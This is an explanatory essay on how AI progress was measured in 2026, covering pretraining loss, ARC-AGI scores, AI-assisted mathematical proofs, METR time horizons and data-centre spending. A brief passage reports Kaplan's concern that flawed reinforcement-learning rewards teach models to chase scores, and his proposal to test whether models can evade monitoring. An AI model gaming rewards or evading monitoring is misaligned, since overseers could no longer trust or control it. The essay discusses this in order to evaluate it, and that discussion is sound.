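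But researchers found the threshold afterwards, so it was not a forecast. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and he doesn't know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70. Almost any impressive result from a model in that range would seem to confirm the prediction. thezvi argues that the models' post-training, tools and amount of reasoning also improve over time, so the fact that mathematical discoveries began at 0.76 doesn't show that the lower loss caused them. A fair test would put two base models, one at 0.90 and one at 0.76, through identical reinforcement learning and then give them the same open problems. Pachocki's post includes no such comparison.

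Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, explain why loss predicts individual skills poorly. As models grow, total loss falls along a smooth curve, while performance on single tasks may rise, level off or get worse. They attribute this to averaging, which mixes the few tokens that matter for a task with many that don't. No simple formula describes all the patterns, so they train a neural network to forecast how performance on a task will change. Their finding is compatible with Pachocki's if his claim is about breadth, since a general measure can rise while some skills decline. It is a problem for anyone who wants to predict whether the next model will have a particular skill.

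Pachocki lists four weaknesses of his own proposal. Companies use different test data, the loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, it misses progress outside pretraining, and its floor, the lowest loss any model could reach, is unknown. The unknown floor limits what readers can infer from the figures about the distance to any goal. Some of OpenAI's code is unpredictable, since no model could predict with certainty what a programmer will name a variable. If that part contributes 0.50 to the loss, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 has removed 47% of the loss that models could ever remove. If it contributes 0.65, the figure is 68%, and a model at 0.68 would have almost nothing left to learn from this test. Pachocki expects smaller gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in ability. A slowing curve would then be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that progress was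 ending or that each gain was adding more ability.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability, as o3 shows by being far more capable than GPT-4o. He adds that a loss target can be gamed, because changing the test's format or how training is organised can change the loss without changing the final model much. For example, a company could move some of its best text from pretraining to a later stage, which would make the base model's loss look worse even though the finished system had read the same text. Pachocki partly anticipates this when he writes that new methods can blur the line between the phases of training.

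Gaming the loss figure matters because Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they would not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan replies that a limit on loss alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He would combine several measures, including benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies.

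Loss measures general intelligence better under some definitions than others. It doesn't account for how much a model had to read to reach a given value, so it can't measure the learning efficiency in Chollet's definition. It also can't detect whether a model keeps what it learns after training, an ability worth a tenth of the score in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. The economic definition depends only on results, and a lower loss helps somewhat to predict them because post-training then starts from a higher level. Loss is therefore best at measuring how much a model has absorbed from existing text. The 2026 record shows that this was still improving quickly, long after many people had expected pretraining to stall.

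## ARC-AGI, a test built to resist memorised skill

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a test that aims to measure how efficiently a system learns, which loss does not capture. The test, now called ARC-AGI after the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, consists of visual puzzles that ordinary people can solve without practice. For years, language models solved almost none of them. By November 2026 the best model scored above 95% on all three versions, and people now argue about whether such models learn quickly or whether their developers found another way to produce this skill.

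### How practice can buy skill

Chollet illustrates the problem with a program that plays a video game from a lookup table. Its developers store a vast number of situations, each paired with a good move. In a new situation, the program copies the move from the most similar stored one. With unlimited data it can play as well as its developers like, but it gets no better at any other game. He thought the neural networks of 2019 were much like this, because they needed many training examples similar to each situation they would meet. Even 30 million examples had not been enough to teach a network to drive.

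His formula for intelligence therefore has three main ingredients. Prior knowledge is what the system starts with. Experience is the new and relevant information it receives while learning a task. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test differs from anything the system has practised. Leaving out some weights, it looks like this:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

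Suppose two programs learn a card game to the same standard. In this invented example, the difficulty is 0.8 for both and each starts with prior knowledge of 0.1. The program that needs experience of 0.1 scores 0.8 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1) = 4, and the one that needs 0.7 scores 0.8 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 1. The lookup table scores close to zero because it succeeds only in situations like those it has stored, where there is almost no difficulty. Chollet defines these quantities through the shortest program that solves the task. Nobody can find that program in general, so the formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests than as a test.

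A fair comparison also requires people and machines to start with similar knowledge. Chollet bases this shared knowledge on Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that people are born with basic ideas about objects that persist and move as wholes, agents that have goals, small numbers, and simple geometry. The puzzles require no other knowledge and contain no words, so a system shouldn't gain much from training on internet text.

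### From coloured grids to games without instructions

The first version has 1,000 puzzles, 200 of them private. Each one gives about three examples of a coloured grid before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every square right. In one of Chollet's puzzles, a red object moves until it touches a blue one. Here is a simplified version with a single row:

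| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | red, empty, empty, empty, blue | empty, empty, empty, red, blue |
| Example 2 | blue, empty, empty, red, empty | blue, red, empty, empty, empty |
| Test | blue, empty, empty, red, red | ? |

The answer is blue, red, red, empty, empty. A lookup table would copy the output of example 2, which has only one red square. A person sees the two red squares as a single object that slides towards the blue one and stops when they touch. The next puzzle has a different rule, so learning this one helps little. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

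Version 2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but chains several rules together. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) explains that each step depends on the result of the one before, so a solver can hardly guess the outcome without working through every step. People need about 300 seconds for a puzzle, compared with 30 for version 1, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each puzzle was solved by at least two untrained people, but the average person gets only about 60% right.

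Version 3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and may have up to five keys, a way to click on a square and an undo button. Nobody tells the player what the objects represent, what the keys do or what completes a level (*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, 2026). The player has to experiment to work out how the game works and what the goal is, and then reach it. The first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

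ARC Prize scores each completed level by dividing the number of moves a good human player needed by the number the model needed, and squaring the result. If the person needed 10 moves, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 40 scores about 6%. Later levels count for more, so a model that finishes only the first three levels of a five-level game gets at most 40%.

ARC Prize had ten people try each game and kept only games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt. So its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that somebody solved each one. An average player scores much lower, because a player who takes twice as many moves as the baseline loses three quarters of the points. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average tester would score 48% on the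 public games.

### How models caught up on versions 1 and 2

| Version | Date | Model | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | about 0% | not given |
| 1 | December 2024 | o3 (preview) | over 75% | about $200 |
| 1 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | $0.17 |
| 2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% | not given |
| 2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| 2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | $0.50 |

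The November figures come from an ARC Prize announcement that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

More pretraining did little to raise scores on version 1. GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even the base models of March 2026 performed poorly. For years the best programs searched through combinations of hand-written operations, and one won a 2020 contest with about 20%. In the 2024 contest, test-time training, which adjusts a network's parameters on each puzzle's examples just before the network answers, reached 53.5%. Then o3, whose base model was about as good as GPT-4o's, passed 75%. The foundation credits o3's ability, gained through reinforcement learning, to reason at length about a new problem. This is some of the clearest evidence that predicting text did not by itself teach models to handle unfamiliar problems.

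o3's score fell to 3% on version 2. Much of the later progress came from loops in which a system proposes an answer, checks it and tries again. The company Poetiq had GPT-5.2 write a program for each puzzle, run it, check the output and correct the mistakes. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that this solved 75% of the public puzzles for under $8 each. The approach suits ARC because every puzzle includes worked examples, and a program that fails to reproduce them must be wrong.

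Practice on similar puzzles probably helped too. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, repeating this millions of times. Keeping the test puzzles private then offers little protection, because the invented ones can closely resemble them. The foundation believes the developers of leading models have done something like this, intentionally or not. Its evidence includes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which described a square as "Green (3)". In ARC, the digit 3 stands for green, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

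Chollet argued in 2019 that a good test should avoid tasks for which developers can generate new examples at will. Version 1 stopped meeting that standard once models became good at writing puzzles, and version 2 kept the same format. High scores on these two versions therefore reflect both better reasoning and the skill he wanted to exclude, which comes from training on large numbers of examples. Nobody outside the companies can separate the two.

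### Version 3 and the question of memory

The designers of version 3 tried to prevent a repeat. Only 25 of its 135 games are public, and these are easier than the private ones and share few of their rules. The official rankings also exclude software written specially for these games. One such program raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one public game from 0% to 97.1% but left it at 0% on another, so it evidently contained its developers' knowledge of particular games.

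At launch the best score was 0.5%. It didn't stay low for long:

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

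thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Fable 5.2's 79% is the record for the standard setup.

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result in July and found that the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn, with a shrinking memory of what it had tried. OpenAI's own products use two settings that avoid this. One keeps the reasoning between moves, and the other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it. With both turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

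According to The Decoder, ARC Prize answered that the official scores use one plain setup so that companies' models compete on equal terms. The foundation has since begun to publish both results, but says in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it still expects a future AGI to manage with the standard setup.

Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different comparisons. The adapted setup adds memory but no information about the games. Because people remember what they were thinking a move ago, it is the better setup for comparing models with people. Memory also seems to matter more than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup even with its reasoning setting at "none", well above its best result in the standard setup. The article adds that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's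 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixed the two setups. The fairer comparison, 62.7% with 7.8%, still shows a very large gain in two months.

The reasons for that gain are less clear. ARC Prize attributed Claude Opus 5's jump to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and observed the model turning games into algebra. GPT-6 Astra went further and invented a compact shorthand for the objects, controls and order of its next moves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without separating their contributions. Training on many artificial games of the same kind would also raise the score. ARC Prize lists this as a form of overfitting and tries to discount it, but can't inspect the companies' training data.

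Keeping more in memory also made the games cheaper to play. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $26,000 in the standard setup and $19,000 in the adapted one. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run cost $24,200 and $4,100. The test uses 55 games, so the cheapest run cost about $75 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

In September ARC Prize wrote of GPT-6 Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", although the model had beaten ARC Prize's human baseline. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most problems at work. Aguilera Briones raises a broader objection, that a definition tied this closely to one kind of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts learning efficiency as a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that.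 Chollet himself wanted an ideal test to come with evidence that success on it correlates with success at real tasks. The best evidence so far is indirect. Models began to do well on versions 1 and 2 around the time they became useful for programming.

### Does the amount of training data still count against the models?

Scores on version 3 count moves within a new game and ignore everything the model read beforehand. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, argued that this reading is the real difference between people and machines. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years, with 15 waking hours a day, that makes:

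2,000 × 15 × 365 × 18 ≈ 200 million words

Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If each token counts as a word, 20 trillion is 100,000 times a person's total and 200 trillion is a million times. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, 1,500 times a person's total, so by this measure the gap has widened as models have improved. Patel thinks AI companies have made little progress on learning efficiency and have mainly added more and better data, including the solutions that reinforcement learning generates.

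The usual reply is that people had billions of years of evolution, which ought to count as their pretraining. Patel answers that the human genome holds about three gigabytes and a leading model takes up terabytes, so evolution can't have stored anything like a trained network. Chollet had made a similar point in 2019: evolution passes information to the genes very slowly, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a long time. Patel suspects that evolution found a good learning procedure and left the learning itself to each lifetime. This is persuasive about storage, but evolution may have needed billions of years of trial and error to find a procedure that fits in three gigabytes. If so, counting only the words in a single lifetime understates what human learning required, though it would also mean that AI researchers haven't yet found an equally good procedure.

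Patel has a second answer, which the appeal to evolution doesn't address. A model that has finished pretraining should be like an educated adult, yet companies still hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill, such as polishing Word documents. An adult who can already program can learn another programming language without a hundred teachers.

Others object that a child takes in far more than words. Patel accepts that sights and sounds might raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would cut the ratio to somewhere between 100 and 10,000. But like LeCun's critics, Patel points out that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as others. This argument again leaves out touch and movement.

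Bigger models learn more from the same text, but building them would not close the gap either. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which has separate terms for model size and data, limits how much this can help. At the balance that makes the best use of computing power, the size term is about 0.84 times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the size term, so the data term could grow 1.84 times without raising the loss. That term shrinks with the amount of data to the power 0.28, so the model would need about one-ninth as much text (1.84^(1/0.28) ≈ 9). Patel gives a factor of ten. Both factors are far too small to close a gap of 100,000 times, at least for models that learn the way today's do.

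The strongest reply is that a trained model can learn quickly within its prompt. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than ARC Prize's human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. If we count only experience with the new game, it learned faster than a typical successful player. This weakens the claim that every new skill requires large amounts of new data. But each game takes a person minutes, whereas learning a trade takes months. The model also keeps nothing from a game once its notes are gone.

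Neither figure exactly fits Chollet's formula. Counting moves leaves out the model's prior knowledge, which goes far beyond the basic ideas people are born with. The million-to-one ratio includes everything the model has read, while Chollet counts only information relevant to the task, and most of the internet has nothing to do with small puzzle games. The true figure lies somewhere in between, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

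Patel also asked how much this matters to the companies, months before deciding that very capable AI was closer than the essay had assumed. A working life is too short for a person to read every public program on GitHub before learning to program competently. A company pays once for a model to do that reading and spreads the cost over billions of conversations, so a model that learns very inefficiently can still be profitable. This works for tasks common enough to train for in advance, but less well in jobs where unfamiliar problems come up every day, and Patel counts software engineering among them.

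## Open mathematics problems and ordinary research work in 2026

A game in ARC-AGI-3 lasts a few minutes, and its designers know the solution. In the same months that models mastered those games, they solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Yet in October 2026 they still failed more than half the time on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Any estimate of the distance to AGI has to account for both the solved problems and the failed tasks.

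Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* traces the run of mathematical results to May, when an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September OpenAI's agents resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that people had solved only one of them before. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. On November 20, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

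### The question Riemann asked

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number t, about one number in every ln t is prime. Adding up 1/ln t for every whole number from 2 to a million gives an estimate of about 78,630 primes, and the true count is 78,498.

Riemann linked the errors in such estimates to the zeros of the zeta function, which are the inputs that make it equal zero. These inputs are complex numbers, so each has a real part and an imaginary part. Apart from a set of zeros that mathematicians already understood, the hypothesis is that every zero has a real part of exactly one half. If so, then for x above a few thousand, the estimate of the number of primes up to x is never wrong by more than this:

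Largest error = √x × ln x ÷ 8π

For a million, the limit is about 550, and the actual error is about 130. A zero anywhere else would eventually cause much larger errors. Computers had checked trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many, so only a proof could settle the question.

### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

AI had already made progress on the Riemann hypothesis. In August, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, an OpenAI model proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

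Alpöge's proof derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov worked in a simpler setting, where the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis is a limit on how many solutions certain equations have. He built a polynomial that has a zero repeated several times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most ten solutions.

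Stepanov's method uses derivatives to count repeated zeros. For example, the polynomial (t − 3)² has a double zero at 3 because both it and its derivative are zero there. Whole numbers have no derivative, so the method doesn't carry over to them directly. Alpöge replaced derivatives with a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) explains that the chain's length grows like the square root of the length of the sum over primes, so a sum a hundred times longer needs a chain about ten times longer.

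The work lasted from early October to mid-November. Alpöge, who had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student, chose the approach and steered Claude to the right setting. Near the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he does not yet consider himself an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Alpöge mostly directed the work, and Claude supplied much of the difficult mathematics.

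### How mathematicians checked it

Alpöge released no ordinary paper. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel can check every step against fixed logical rules. The kernel doesn't need to know how anyone found the proof, and nobody has to read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it a day later, after four checks:

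1. They confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained this statement, and experts had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result without errors.
3. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib. This matters because a proof could quietly redefine the zeta function and then prove something trivial about it.
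4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted an exported copy of the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked the proof separately and also found no errors. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that on November 25 Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. All six checkers that Rubinstein ran accepted that version too.

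Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. Rubinstein's 265-page guide still relies on thirteen intermediate statements that it doesn't prove. Alpöge had mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later called the figure a joke and said the code was full of "garbage". International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard called it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium prizes, has not decided whether Alpöge should get the money.

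### A sphere that is not smoothly a sphere

Two weeks later, in six papers dated December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any smooth space topologically the same as the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly the same. The four-dimensional sphere is the counterpart of a ball's surface, which is a two-dimensional sphere. Two spaces are topologically the same if a continuous map with a continuous inverse pairs up their points. They are smoothly the same if the map and its inverse can both be smooth, with no corners or infinitely steep places.

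GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³. The function is smooth, and its inverse, the cube root, is continuous but infinitely steep at zero, so this map fails the smooth test. To disprove the conjecture, the model had to find a space for which every possible map fails.

Nobody can try every map, so the proof uses an invariant, a quantity that must be equal for any two spaces that are smoothly the same. If it differs, the spaces are not smoothly the same. The main paper uses an invariant from the study of knots, while the Lean proof counts solutions to certain equations from physics. Lean accepted the proof that at least one such "exotic" sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many, but the Lean proof does not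 cover that result.

### How much this proves about general ability

The Riemann hypothesis is hard to explain as a case of companies publicising whichever famous problems happen to suit their models. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that for three decades people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. The proof also came far earlier than expected. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

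The results also bear on the worry that a model trained on human text can learn people's concepts but not invent new ones. Tao said in March that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis because solving it would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, said OpenAI's earlier quasi-Riemann proof mostly combined ideas people had already toyed with. At first glance, the full Riemann proof struck him as completely different. If he still thinks so after reading it closely, the worry will look much weaker, at least in mathematics. But Alpöge supplied some of the new ideas, so we can't tell from the proof what Claude would have invented without him.

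It is less certain that the ability carries over to other work. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics has an unusual advantage because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. If a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 99% chance of finding one in about 4,600 attempts, and a reliable checker can identify it without anyone reading the failures. A wedding planner gets one attempt, and no program can predict whether the guests will get along. Jakub Pachocki argues that falling pretraining loss opened the way to these mathematical results, but that doesn't settle whether it opens the way to everything else.

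### Time horizons on checkable tasks

The most widely used measure of longer work comes from METR. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to its successes and failures. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these results from METR's earlier set of tasks:

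| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain. METR's range for it was 5 to 66 hours, because the hardest tasks took people only about 30 hours and Opus 4.6 could already solve some of them. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to time. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. In November METR reported results on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, on which public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours. It estimated that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

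The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning, objects that 50% is a low bar. Marcus (2026), in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, notes that METR's results at 80% success look much less dramatic. Claude Mythos Preview, the leading model on the chart early in the year, had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80%. METR's curve assumes that the odds of success shrink by a fixed factor each time a task gets twice as long. For this model the factor was two, which gives a simple formula:

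Success rate = horizon ÷ (horizon + task length)

With a 16-hour horizon, the model would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks of up to 50 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 10 minutes. These figures are guesses based on extending the curve. Part of Marcus's complaint is that METR does not publish results at those levels. He adds that the tasks cover only software, and that recent gains may come largely from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checkers instead of bigger models.

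His point about reliability is right, but it affects the level more than the trend. By his own account, the 80% curve has the same general shape, so requiring higher reliability delays a milestone without preventing it. The objection about tools matters if the question is whether scale alone is enough, but it matters very little for the economic definition of AGI, because a system that outperforms people by using a code interpreter still outperforms them.

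### Success on ordinary research tasks

Until late 2026, there was little evidence of how well models did on tasks that were not designed as tests. OpenAI published figures from its own research in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), and added to them in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Between March and October, its models' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

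These figures are far below what the benchmark would suggest. By the formula above, a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete a three-hour task 90% of the time. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technologist and writer Ramez Naam (2026) calculates from the companies' figures that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The OpenAI figure is generous, because Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and broken tools.

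Some of this gap comes from how people measure length. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, while an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. A 16-minute job for one of OpenAI's researchers might take an outsider more than two and a half hours, which would cut Naam's factor of 33 to about 3. METR was aware of this problem. But unfamiliarity with a project also limits the models, which start out as outsiders too. The researcher remembers which experiment failed last month and why the team stopped using a certain library, while the model has to guess unless somebody writes this down for it.

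Differences in how easily work can be checked explain more of the gap. Lee points out that benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, whereas people at work often have to decide what needs doing and may disagree about whether someone did it well. The spread in OpenAI's figures is consistent with this. A model that monitors a training run can compare the loss with the expected curve, but serving code has to be correct, fast and compatible with a large existing system. A model with a 46% success rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, and a perfect checker would identify the successful one. Someone who has to review all five by hand may be better off doing the job themselves.

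Task length also seems to explain less of the failure in real work than in the benchmark. If the benchmark's formula applied to OpenAI's tasks, 80% success at 16 minutes would imply about 26% at three hours, but OpenAI reports 46%. This slower decline suggests that many failures come from causes that affect short and long tasks alike, such as an unclear request. A model that can work for longer won't necessarily understand the request any better, so it may not be more reliable.

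People overcome many of these problems by learning on the job. A new researcher who misreads a request in the first week usually understands it by the tenth, whereas a model improves only through notes, longer prompts or the next round of training. The benchmark doesn't measure this difference because each task is separate, and nobody expects the person doing it to get better at the employer's other tasks.

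Naam also argues that the gap is widening. At 80% success, the length of task that OpenAI's models could handle grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The results at 50% success are more favourable to the forecasters. Applying the same rough formula to OpenAI's rise from 23% to 46% gives a task length of about 0.9 hours in March and 2.6 hours in October. That is a doubling every four to five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark. Both trends could be real if models are quickly getting better at long tasks but only slowly becoming dependable on short ones. The slower trend matters more to a company that wants to replace workers, but the faster one may be enough for a company that wants help with research and whose staff check the results.

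### How much AI is speeding up AI research

That second use may already have had a large effect. In the autumn of 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, the company's index of benchmarks, had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled in pace, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. According to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and writes about AI risk, METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If progress is twice as fast, AI adds about 80% to the old pace and everything else adds about 20%.

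METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. It accepted that something else, such as a research breakthrough, could have started the speed-up, but doubted that this could explain why it lasted. It also had evidence from the people involved, including a researcher who said staff find promising directions because they can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". A model that fails on half of its tasks can still be very useful in this way, because the loss or score shows whether an experiment worked, so a team can easily discard the failures. METR learned that most of the benefit came from this kind of assistance, not from models working alone. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish by August, under human supervision.

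Outsiders can't fully assess the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's report. Toby Ord interprets the rest differently. He argues that the Mythos models came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and that allowing for this leaves progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the benchmark scores were never METR's main evidence, only the part Anthropic left in. His reply is fair to METR, but readers have to trust evidence they can't see. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

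Anthropic may instead have sped up because it started large-scale reinforcement learning later and was catching up, as nostalgebraist suggested. Claude's help with research would then have played a smaller part. The timing fits both explanations, since October 2025 is also about when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. METR acknowledged that the speed-up looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones, and that catching up could be the reason.

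The two explanations lead to different predictions. A company that is catching up should slow down once it reaches the front, and Claude Fable 5.2 already holds the record in ARC-AGI-3's standard setup. If Anthropic keeps improving at twice its old pace through 2027 without a matching rise in spending, late adoption of reinforcement learning will become a poor explanation. Anthropic expects the pace to hold. In August it put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, the threshold at which it has promised stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers, and Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has passed the threshold.

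## The data centre build-out: Colossus 2, Horinger and the money behind them

The research that METR measured at Anthropic and the finished models that customers use both run on chips in very large data centres. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs projection that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026. The figure for four leading Chinese companies is about $102 billion. But in December Anthropic revealed that it had trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than outsiders supposed, which makes the purpose of this spending less clear.

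### Two sites compared

SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, owns Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, owns the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate the size of such sites largely from satellite photographs, as Cottier and Bye (2026) explain in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling units show roughly how much power it can handle. At Horinger, the researchers combined these power estimates with Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips the buildings probably contain. They also looked for water vapour and moving fans as signs that a building was running.

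Epoch AI compares chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 counts as two. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that this unit ignores memory and software, which also affect how much useful work a chip does. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) and *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

| | Colossus 2 | Horinger |
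|---|---|---|
| Chips | about 440,000 Nvidia B200 and B300 | about 105,000 Huawei Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B |
| Capacity in H100-equivalents | 1,112,000 | 81,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 946 megawatts | 170 megawatts |
| Estimated cost | $35.8 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Expected capacity | 1,824,000 by early 2027 | 141,000 by early 2028 |

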